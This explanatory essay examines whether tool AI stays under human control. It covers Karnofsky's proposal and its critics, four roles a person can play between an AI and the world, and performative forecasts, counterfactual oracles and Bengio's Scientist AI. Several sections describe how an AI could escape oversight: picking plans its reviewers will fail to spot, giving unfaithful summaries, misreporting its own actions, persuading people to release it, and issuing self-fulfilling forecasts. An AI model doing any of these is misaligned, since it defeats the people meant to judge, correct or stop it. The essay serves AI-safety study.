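# Whether tool AI needs people to affect the world, and what changes when it does not

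## Tool AI, agent AI and the argument that people stay in between

A tool AI works out answers or plans and shows them to a person, who decides whether to act on them. An agent AI works out what to do and then does it. A route planner on a phone is a tool and a self-driving car is an agent, although the two may do much of the same calculation.

The distinction between tool AI and agent AI comes from a debate about how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. One position holds that a tool stays under human control however good it becomes, because its answers affect the world only through people. This position depends entirely on that condition, human mediation. The condition fails wherever an AI system takes direct action, meaning it changes something outside itself without a person deciding on that step.

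### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from a dispute about a charity. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, for its opinion of the Singularity Institute, a small research group (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that worked on the dangers of future AI. In May 2012, GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, explained why he would not recommend the Institute. His post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), listed several objections, the second of which was that the Institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. LessWrong credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

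Karnofsky understood the Institute to expect that someone would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. This machine would have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and would reshape the world to make the score as high as possible. The Institute therefore wanted to find a function that was safe to maximise. Karnofsky thought that even success at this would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined a function with a formal argument for its safety, checked by 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people alive, and still put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 per cent. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on a theory nobody had been able to test.

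His alternative was a program that does not act on its own calculations. In his definition, agents and tools both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what A would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P.

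His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the suggestion. No utility function drives the program, although one could be fitted to its behaviour, as to any behaviour.

Karnofsky therefore saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users intentionally. A system that maximises some quantity in the world may have a reason to mislead people if that would raise the quantity. A tool's first step is to find out what would raise P, and its second is to display the finding. Neither step is an instruction to raise anything, so the program has no reason to influence the user's choice. He wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something was a category error, though it might misinterpret a question and rank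 the wrong option first.

He had worked much of this out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's side. The emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) include a sketch of the tool as a short program. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. If the program executed that action instead of reporting it, it would be an agent.

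The sketch works only if two things are true. First, the program must be able to predict well without doing harm in the process. Tallinn's doubts centered on this requirement, and he called the prediction function a rug under which all the potential problems had been swept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, responding for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), said that a system which only shows plans has hidden hazards too. Second, programmers must be able to separate the calculating from the executing. Karnofsky believed they could in nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson gave its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky suspected that intelligence in general works this way, with the weighing of options complete before any action starts, though he said he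 was not highly confident of it.

### Tool, oracle and agent

The oracle is an older idea that resembles the tool. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle and a tool look alike from the outside because both only give answers. Karnofsky distinguished them by what goes on inside, which the definition of an oracle leaves open. The oracles he had read about were agents in a box. They had their own utility functions, and people hoped either to contain them by force or to design those functions so carefully that the oracles would "wish" to be helpful. His tool had no motivations, so there was nothing in it to restrain.

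Readers found this boundary unclear. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), one reader suggested that an oracle has a goal that outlasts the question, such as answering questions well in general, and so might have a motive to interfere with things the question was not about, while a tool would only report which plans score highest on P. The same reader was not sure this distinction would hold in a working system. Whether or not it does, "oracle" can still mean any AI confined to answering questions, whatever its goals, which makes a question-answering tool with no goals one kind of oracle.

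"Agent" also has a narrower and a wider sense. Karnofsky uses the narrower one, in which an agent acts to maximise a parameter. The wider one is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes as a starting point. It counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a program that clicks a button on a web page for its user. This sense is more useful for a question about human mediation, because a program that clicks without a person deciding on the click bypasses people whether or not it has a goal. The wider sense also covers systems that act only on request. Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to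 operate in the world. Genies and sovereigns are both agents in the wider sense, since both act on what they have worked out.

Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. He announced a change of mind about AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had guessed that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they had something like the tool argument in mind, but when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared, he did not see any AI researcher use that argument against it. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and thought this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a program had reached its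 answer. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Most of these reasons concern whether developers can build such tools, rather than whether a working tool would be safer than an agent.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre also uses the term "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He means AI under guaranteed human control, where people are centrally involved in what the system does and do not delegate key decisions to it. His category is looser than Karnofsky's because it includes systems with some autonomy, provided that someone can quantify the chance of failure and justify the estimate. He also claims less for tools than Karnofsky does, writing that they are not inherently unsafe, which is different from being safe. He illustrates this by contrasting a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

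Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the word "tool" on other grounds. She was answering the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently cannot do, and that people should stay in control. Her claim is about what kind of thing an AI is, so it doesn't settle whether people actually stand between an AI and its effects. Software that moved money without asking anyone would presumably still be a tool by her definition, but an agent by Karnofsky's.

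As of late 2026, people widely use the leading models as agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 software tools available to such agents by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. Whether people stay between an AI and the world is therefore a practical question about systems already in use.

### The argument

Karnofsky never set his case out as a list of premises, but his post and his emails to Tallinn supply the parts. Put in order, they are these:

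1. The system only informs.
2. Its answers change nothing in the world unless people act on them.
3. People judge an answer before they act on it.
4. This arrangement will last.

The system must only inform people, even while it is still calculating. Tallinn worried about a program that would seize resources, in the extreme case the whole planet, to work out its answer. Karnofsky replied that a computer, like a person, must be able to estimate what an action would do without performing it, and that he could not see how a calculation on given data would start to interfere with anything. Gathering new data was a harder case, since looking things up is a kind of action. In the 2012 post, Karnofsky treated the data as fixed. If the best answer called for more, the program would display what to collect and why, and people would decide. He allowed one exception for a set of simple, safe actions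 chosen in advance, such as queries to a Google service.

The next premise is that tool AI affects the world only when people act on its output. Google Maps is the best example, because it suggests a route but does not drive the car. Likewise, even a fully correct formula for a new drug cures nobody until a chemist makes the drug and a doctor prescribes it.

But people can act on an answer without thinking about it, so the argument needs a separate premise about judgement. The second step of Karnofsky's definition is meant to make judgement possible by showing the user the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives along with the recommendation. In Armstrong's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, but a tool shows people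 both plans and they pick the second.

The argument has to include the premise that people will stay in between, because a tool is easy to convert into an agent. Tallinn pointed out that someone need only write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly puts questions to the tool and carries out its replies. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be simple, but he thought that people do not connect software to anything that acts until they are very confident that it is safe. In his view, a programmer who released an agent in a race for power would be defying conventional wisdom, and the remedy would be security against such programmers. He did not think that self-improvement had to end the arrangement either, since a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a new tool. His version of the premise is conditional, though, because he expected people to drop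 particular steps of review, at least for data collection, once experience had shown that the process worked as intended.

If all four premises hold, two conclusions follow. The first is that nothing large happens that people did not choose, and the second is that an answer is worth only what people make of it. The first concerns oversight, which is people's ability to notice, stop, correct and answer for what an AI system does. The second concerns value, and it does not require people to judge answers carefully. If a system only informs, and its answers do nothing until people act, then an answer that nobody takes up has no effect and so no value of that kind. The conclusion about oversight does require careful judgment, since a person who carries out whatever appears on the screen has chosen very little. Neither conclusion can be extended to next year without the premise that the arrangement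 will last.

"People" in these conclusions means whoever has the tool. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a general-purpose version of Google Maps would not be safe in everyone's hands. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program escaping human control. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by others. The argument supports only the conclusion that some human being chose what happened. The choice could still be bad, and the people it affects may have no part in it.

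The argument that people stay in between is easier to examine for a near-perfect tool, meaning a tool AI whose answers are almost always right and which has no goals of its own. Existing tools make mistakes, so a dispute about them quickly turns into a dispute about accuracy, which better software could settle. Assuming a near-perfect tool sets aside both error and hidden motives, leaving only the human role to examine. If people using such a tool keep control of events, they do so because they stand between its answers and the world. If they lose control, the cause is how they ask for, read and follow the answers, or that they no longer stand in between.

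Even a correct answer addresses only the question the tool was asked. The user supplies the parameter P, and the tool finds the action that would raise P the most, regardless of its other effects. Killing everyone is a correct answer to Armstrong's request as worded. So even if the tool makes no errors, the person reading its answer has to decide whether anybody wants the result.

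## Four ways a person can stand between an AI and the world

One person standing between an AI and the world may decide whether anybody wants a result. Another may type in a command that a program suggested, or press a button marked "approve", perhaps without deciding anything about the result. All of these can count as human mediation, but people have far more control in some cases than in others.

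To state the condition exactly, we need to separate four roles a person can have: carrying out the act, approving it, judging it on its merits, and choosing the task. The literature has no agreed names for these roles, so the labels used here are new.

### The roles and their tests

The test for each role is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had thought differently. What they would have had to think differently about depends on the role.

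A person carries out an act when their own movements or keystrokes cause a change in the world. The test is whether they could have prevented the change by doing nothing. A nurse who gives an injection that a program recommended meets this test, and so does someone who copies a program's text into an email and sends it. Neither needs to understand or like what the program produced.

A person approves an act when it can go ahead only after they say yes, and a no would stop it. If a program announces a payment and sends it an hour later unless somebody objects, a person who never opened the message has not approved the payment, because the program could send it without a yes.

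Judging an act on its merits takes more than approving it. The person's opinion has to depend on what the act is like, and the outcome has to depend on that opinion. We can test for approval by imagining a different decision on the same proposal, but to test for judgement we have to imagine a different proposal. If the AI had proposed something bad by the person's own standards, would the person have thought worse of it, and would that have changed what happened? Someone who says yes to everything fails the first condition, even if saying no would stop the AI. A passenger who sees that a self-driving taxi is about to take a wrong turn but cannot stop it fails the second, because their opinion, though correct, doesn't affect where the taxi goes.

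A person chooses the task when the AI works on it because that person wanted it done. The test is whether the AI would have done different work, and so produced a different outcome, if the person had wanted something else. In Karnofsky's definition of a tool, this person supplies the parameter P.

Human mediation means that every effect of an AI's output on the world passes through an act that some person carries out or approves. Choosing the task is not enough. If a person tells a program to find a flight and it pays for one without asking, the program takes direct action. The condition does not require anyone to judge the output.

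None of the tests gives an answer until somebody specifies the outcome. If a clerk refuses to send a letter on Monday but a colleague sends it on Tuesday, the clerk's opinion affects when the letter goes out but not whether it does.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four cases where people are present but may not be in control. The courier and the drivers have two rows each because their answers depend on the outcome.

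| Case | Carries out? | Approves? | Judges? | Chooses the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pasted unread | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plan approved in one click | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Courier: his own delivery | Yes | Yes | Only as a delivery | No |
| Courier: the plan it serves | One step | No | No | No |
| Driver: her own trip | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she compares routes | Yes |
| Driver: the city's traffic | A tiny share | No | No | No |

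In the first case, somebody asks a chatbot for a script to tidy a folder of photographs, pastes it into the command line without reading it, and presses Enter. Nothing would have happened without that person, so human mediation holds. But the person would also have run a script that erased the folder, because they didn't read it.

Many people who use such code are more careful than this and partly judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A developer who does this judges the code only for faults the tests can detect. Judging is therefore a matter of degree, and saying that somebody judged a proposal is incomplete without saying which faults they would have noticed.

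The one-click case differs from the pasted code only in who carries out the act. An agent displays a plan for reorganising a company's shared files, an employee clicks "approve" without reading it, and the agent moves the files. By Karnofsky's definition, the chatbot in the pasted-code case is a tool and the program that moves the files is an agent. Yet the employee has no less control than the person at the command line, since both could have stopped the act but would not have noticed anything wrong with it.

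Reading the plan would help the employee only if the agent then followed it. Mitchell and colleagues also report that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If the agent departs from the plan, even a careful reader has judged actions the agent never took. The employee could still have prevented the whole episode by refusing, so the approval was real, but it covered an act the employee had not seen.

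A courier collects a sealed box at one address and leaves it at another. The box is one part of a plan that an AI has worked out, and other people are bringing the rest. The courier can judge whether the job pays properly and whether the address looks safe. He cannot judge the plan, whether a person or an AI system hired him, because he does not know it exists. If everyone else involved knows as little as he does, people carry out every step of the plan without anyone judging it. Refusing the job may also make little difference, because if another courier took it, the box would still arrive, only later.

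The courier lacks control because of ignorance, but drivers who follow a navigation app lack it for a different reason. Each driver knows where she is going and can ignore the suggested route, as Karnofsky stressed in his example of *Google Maps*. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses the same example to argue against him. It says that directions are meant to be followed, and that when countless drivers follow them, the drivers become "appendages" of the app and its advice changes the traffic. It adds that if the app finds the best route for each driver separately, the result can be worse for everybody.

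The essay mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra route makes every journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows everybody a back street that leads from the end of one narrow road to the start of the other and takes almost no time to drive. A driver who uses it avoids both wide roads and would at first need only 40 minutes, so the app's recommendation is correct. Once all 4,000 drivers use it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and each trip takes 80. Nobody gains by returning to an old route, which would now take 85.

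If one driver ignores the app, she arrives five minutes later and everybody else arrives 0.6 seconds sooner. If all the drivers ignored it, each would save 15 minutes. Even a near-perfect tool could have this effect, because every recommendation was correct for the driver who received it. Each driver passes all four tests for her own trip, but she carries out only one part in 4,000 of the traffic as a whole, and nobody ever asks the drivers as a group which traffic they would prefer.

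The company behind the app, by contrast, could score routes by the delay that each car adds for everybody, and the app would then keep most of the cars out of the back street. In that sense the company chooses the task for the whole city, whether or not anybody at the company has thought about it that way. It is less clear how often navigation apps worsen traffic on real roads. The essay reports that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, regularly accuse them of it, but gives no measurements.

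### A credit score as a decision

European judges have had to settle whether the program or the person makes the decision when a program informs and a person acts. SCHUFA, a private company in Germany, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions about contracts. This defence closely resembles the premises that a tool only informs and that its answers change nothing until people act.

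Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Where a lender draws strongly on the score in this way, Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

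The judges also wanted to ensure that people could get an explanation of their score. If the score merely prepared the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, and banks generally do not have the information to explain it themselves.

A bank employee may well carry out the refusal and approve it, and the bank is free to disregard the score. The judges gave more weight to what lenders do in practice than to what they could do. Their evidence bears on judging because it suggests that an employee's own opinion of an applicant seldom changes the result, but it is weaker than the test for judging. A bank that refuses nearly everybody with a low score may be following the score blindly, or it may be examining each application and finding that the score is right. Telling the two apart would require seeing what the bank does when the score is wrong. This would be especially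 hard with a near-perfect tool, because careful and careless readers would both accept almost every answer. The evidence also doesn't show how freely banks decide about applicants with high scores.

Article 22 has not changed since the ruling, although the EU is considering amendments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, described the proposed version of Article 22 as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states in the Council of the EU appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still worded Article 22 as a right but clarified the exception for contracts. Under that draft, a company could automate a decision on an application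 even if a human could also make it. The applicant could still ask for a human to intervene and could contest the decision.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Rijo reported that none of the package was law yet (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does.

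### Other accounts of the human role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can do little more than watch the agent and switch it off. As autonomy rises, the user carries out less and then approves less. The user's judgement does not decline in the same order, since an operator can paste code unread and an observer can study every line of a log. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that formal descriptions of the user's changing role miss the mental effort each change demands.

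The popular phrase "human in the loop" is even looser. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* finds three meanings in the technology industry's use of it. In one, people choose the task by giving an AI its instructions. In another, the AI hands control to a person at key moments. Operator, an OpenAI agent that could book restaurants and buy concert tickets, let its user type in the payment details, so the user carried out one step of the purchase and could stop it by refusing.

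The remaining way is for a person to review the AI's finished work. This counts as judging only if the review comes before the work has any effect. Someone who finds a charge for unwanted tickets on a bank statement may get the money back, but they are correcting something the agent has already done directly.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that current agents require one user to pursue a goal while also giving permission, checking accuracy and thinking about safety. Most of their requirements for effective oversight concern judgement. They argue that a person who approves an agent's steps must assess each one as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, follow the overall plan and know what the agent has already done. The person must also be able to inspect the process independently, since agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. A person who meets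 none of these requirements can still click "approve", and the agent will proceed. Mitchell and colleagues add that repeated requests for permission can make people stop paying attention to what they approve.

### What people gain by approving a plan

Yudkowsky thought that anyone building a planning tool should understand, on a technical level, what routing its plans through a human accomplishes. He admitted in his reply to Karnofsky that he had thought a good deal about what people gain, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but had made little progress on stating it precisely.

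The gain from involving a person depends on their role. When people carry out a plan, it can go no faster than they work, and it stops if they all refuse. Approving a plan gives a person a veto, which is useful only if they have a reason to use it, and judging the plan supplies that reason. Choosing the task limits what the AI works on but not the means it proposes, as Armstrong's example of ending suffering by killing everyone shows.

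For approval, a simple formula also gives the amount. Let *b* be the share of an AI's proposals that are bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad one and refuses it, and *s* the chance that a refusal stops the act. The share of proposals that are bad and go ahead anyway is *b*(1 − *ds*). Suppose 10 proposals in 1,000 are bad and a refusal always works. A reviewer who recognises and refuses 60 per cent of the bad ones lets four through, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading lets all ten through, because *d* is zero. The passenger in the taxi also prevents nothing, because *s* is zero even though *d* is high.

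Even experts who read carefully may have a low *d*. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can verify that the protein will fold as the AI predicts. People chose the task and will approve and carry out the work, but they cannot judge the answer by reading it. They would have to make a little of the protein and test it, provided that this first step is safe.

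The formula also treats *d* as a fixed property of the reviewer. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this when he wanted designers to understand the risk in an AI that reasons about the thoughts of the human watching it. If such an AI searches for plans that its reader will accept, the bad plans it finds will tend to be those the reader is least likely to recognise as bad, so *d* will fall even if the reader is as careful as before. The tests for the four roles don't measure the size of this effect, because they apply to what a person does with a proposal and not to how the AI selected it.

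## Whether a system that only answers can still steer its readers

The argument's first premise is that the system only informs. Since every useful answer affects the person who reads it, this must mean that nothing in the system picks answers for their effects on people. An AI that searches for plans its reader will accept violates this premise, because it picks plans partly for how the reader will respond. A hidden goal could cause a violation, but so could a scoring rule that a programmer wrote for another purpose.

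### The step that reports the answer

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program. Yudkowsky called four parts of it "magical", meaning only that nobody had explained how they would work. The program must understand what the user wants, predict what an action would cause, find a good plan without trying every possible action, and explain the plan to the user.

The sketch finds a plan by checking every possible action, which no real planner can do. In Yudkowsky's example, a computer can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers worked for some 30 years before they had a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. In 2012 they still could not compute the shortest solution to every position. For harder problems, the user will get a good plan, but which one will depend partly on what the search method finds easily. This is true even of a near-perfect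 tool, because a question can have many correct answers.

Reporting, which looks like the easiest of the four parts in Google Maps, is hard for most plans because they don't fit on a screen the way a route does. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations with a numerical rating at the end of each. Nobody can read that, so the programmers will want the program to give explanations that people understand. The program then needs a model of the user, and it has to choose among possible explanations by predicting what each would lead the user to believe. Yudkowsky argued that "showing someone a plan" sounds harmless in English, but formally it is a search over things to tell a person, scored by their effect on that person's mind.

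He illustrated the danger with a case from a reader's comment. A patient asks a program how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that he cannot, that he will die soon, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable, having predicted that the patient will end his life when he reads it. He does. The answer gets a perfect score on the question he asked, because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, and its claim that he would die soon has also come true.

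Scoring the program differently only changes how it fails. If it scores explanations by how good the outcome is, a false statement that leads people to that outcome will score well. If it scores them by how happy the user ends up, it may score highest by talking the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky thought that every precise version of "just make suggestions" would turn out to have some such flaw, though he did not think any particular failure was certain.

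None of this requires the program to have goals of its own, but its score must cover the report as well as the actions. In Karnofsky's sketch, the program scores only the actions and then prints the highest-scoring one. A defender of tools could therefore insist on a fixed format for reports, like a map. That works while the plan is short enough to show in full. A plan of a million steps has to be shortened, and a fixed rule for doing so, such as "show the ten most expensive steps", would hide any harm in the cheaper ones.

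Armstrong described the same gap from the reader's side. The best plan for some large aim will be more like a list of instructions to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician, or simply a string of commands to type, than one line saying what the plan does to humanity. People cannot tell from such a list where the plan leads, so they judge a summary instead. If the summary is not faithful, even people who judge it carefully have not judged the plan.

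Armstrong also showed that a faithful summary is hard to define. If the test is whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good, then a summary that described a plan to lobotomise everyone as a plan to cure everyone could pass, because lobotomised people might agree to anything. Letting people choose the best of several summaries does not solve the problem, because they would already have to know the plan to compare them. Developers could train the system on small problems where people can check the summaries, but good results there would not guarantee good summaries of plans that change the whole world. He suggested spot checks but considered them a weak safeguard.

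People can also stop partway through a plan. Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing named individuals one after another. An agent could start on it directly, but people following a tool's advice would soon become suspicious and stop. The plan would fail, and a tool that predicted this would give it a low score. The same scoring also gives higher scores to plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

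One of Armstrong's readers objected that his argument assumes long chains of reasoning that nobody can inspect. If a tool's workings were readable, people could check the plan itself, perhaps with help from weaker AIs that monitored stronger ones. This is a fair reply, but it depends on transparency that deep learning has made harder to get, as Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

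Even a forecast that is a single number can change what happens. Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the chance that it comes true.

Suppose a newspaper's AI announces how likely a bank is to fail, and the bank's depositors read the newspaper. If the AI announces a 20 per cent risk, most of them leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If it announces a 95 per cent risk, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 95 per cent chance of failing. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning that over many such cases the event happens as often as forecast, so someone who checked the AI's record would find nothing wrong with either.

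Now suppose that the developers reward the AI for accuracy after the event. They count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, and measure the error as the square of the distance between the forecast and the result. The expected errors are:

- Low risk announced: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16
- High risk announced: 0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

Announcing the run on the bank makes it nearly certain and therefore easier to predict, which cuts the expected error by about 70 per cent. Training on this reward therefore pushes the AI towards the announcement that ruins the bank, even though nobody has asked it to harm the bank and it has not published a false forecast.

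Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who cannot influence the outcome get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters who can influence the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after taking account of its publication. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from extreme forecasts such as 0 or 100 per cent, so the reward can make forecasts dishonest as well as harmful.

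Their paper uses its own example of a bank, with a formula that gives the real chance of a run for every possible announcement. The announced and real chances match at three fixed points, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under squared error, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent tie, with an expected error of 0.09 each. The AI would score best by announcing that a run is certain, even though it would not believe this. The formula then puts the real chance at 94.6 per cent, and the expected error falls to 0.054.

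Better scoring rules help only a little. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical because they must penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They also still favour one extreme fixed point over the rest. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule achieves the same precision.

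A different way of training removes the preference altogether. Developers can treat the results of the last forecast as fixed, move the next forecast towards them, publish it, and repeat. In the bank with three fixed points, an AI that starts below 60 per cent will then settle at 10, and one that starts above 60 will settle at 90. The AI has no incentive to steer people towards a run, but its forecast still influences them, and the starting number, which may be arbitrary, decides whether the bank is likely to survive.

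### Oracles that earn nothing when people read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a much worse case, in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence maximises its reward and could send at least one message that would persuade people to release it. They also assumed that release would bring the highest reward of all, so an ordinary oracle would send that message. They proposed two oracle designs that would not send it.

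Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Someone asks it to predict a quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the real value of *F* and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward, and people see the answer only after the system has shut the oracle down. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the answer, *S* is its score, and *I* is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise.

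Under this rule, the oracle gets no reward for persuading readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. It does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody saw the answer. In the newspaper example, that value is the bank's risk of failure when no forecast is published, and the oracle would gain nothing by announcing a run.

The answers therefore describe a world slightly different from the one their readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast stayed hidden, a company earned a fixed amount. When people read the forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8 once people read the forecast. The forecast would have had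 to be 10.5 to come true after publication. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

People sometimes want to know what would happen if no forecast were made. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want predictions that will turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. The paper also moves the erasures into the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be thrown away.

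The counterfactual design restricts what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer without being open to manipulation, and if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after every erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and the protection would be lost.

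The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe are safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might rise. Its reward must depend on the current question alone, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several answers. Combining oracles brings the danger back. If people trust any five-bit message and take one from each of two oracles, they receive one of 1,024 possible ten-bit messages, and nobody has established that ten-bit messages are safe.

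Limiting a system to a short list of answers prevents it from writing a long persuasive message, but not from making self-fulfilling forecasts. Even if the only allowed answers are "run" and "no run", answering "run" can cause a run that ruins the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against such questions, where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

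A reward scheme also has to produce the kind of system its designers intended. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safest oracle would be blind to the effects of its own predictions, but training is unlikely to produce one by default, and nobody knew at the time how to make that more likely. Counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that hiding their answers makes them blind in this way.

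### The Scientist AI predictor

In July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, many of them at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, proposed a way to train for something close to that blindness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the design the Scientist AI and traces the danger to how developers train today's language models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which selects answers by their effect on the reader, much as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

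The Scientist AI would learn from human writing without imitating it. Before training, a program sorts the data into two kinds of record. It records direct measurements, computational results and proven statements as facts. For nearly everything else, it records that a particular source made a particular claim at a particular time. One of the paper's examples is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the Society wrote this, and the system can learn from that record without taking the claim as a fact.

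A system that learned only who had said what would be of little use, so training also has to teach it to estimate whether "X" is true when the data contain only "someone claimed X". A component called the Explainer proposes possible causes for each record, and when the record is a claim, these must include the claim being true. One fact can explain why many people in different countries and languages have written the same thing, so Bengio and colleagues expect that the simplest explanation of all the records will usually include the facts behind them. A user could then ask how likely X is and get an estimate of whether X is true, rather than a prediction of what people would say about it.

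The designers train the predictor to approximate one particular set of probabilities, the Bayesian posterior. To define it, they start with a broad range of possible causal models of the world, give more weight to the simpler ones, and then adjust the weights according to how well each model explains a fixed set of data. The resulting probability for any statement depends only on the starting weights and the data. In the paper's sense, a predictor is honest if it comes close to this target, even if the target is wrong because the data were poor.

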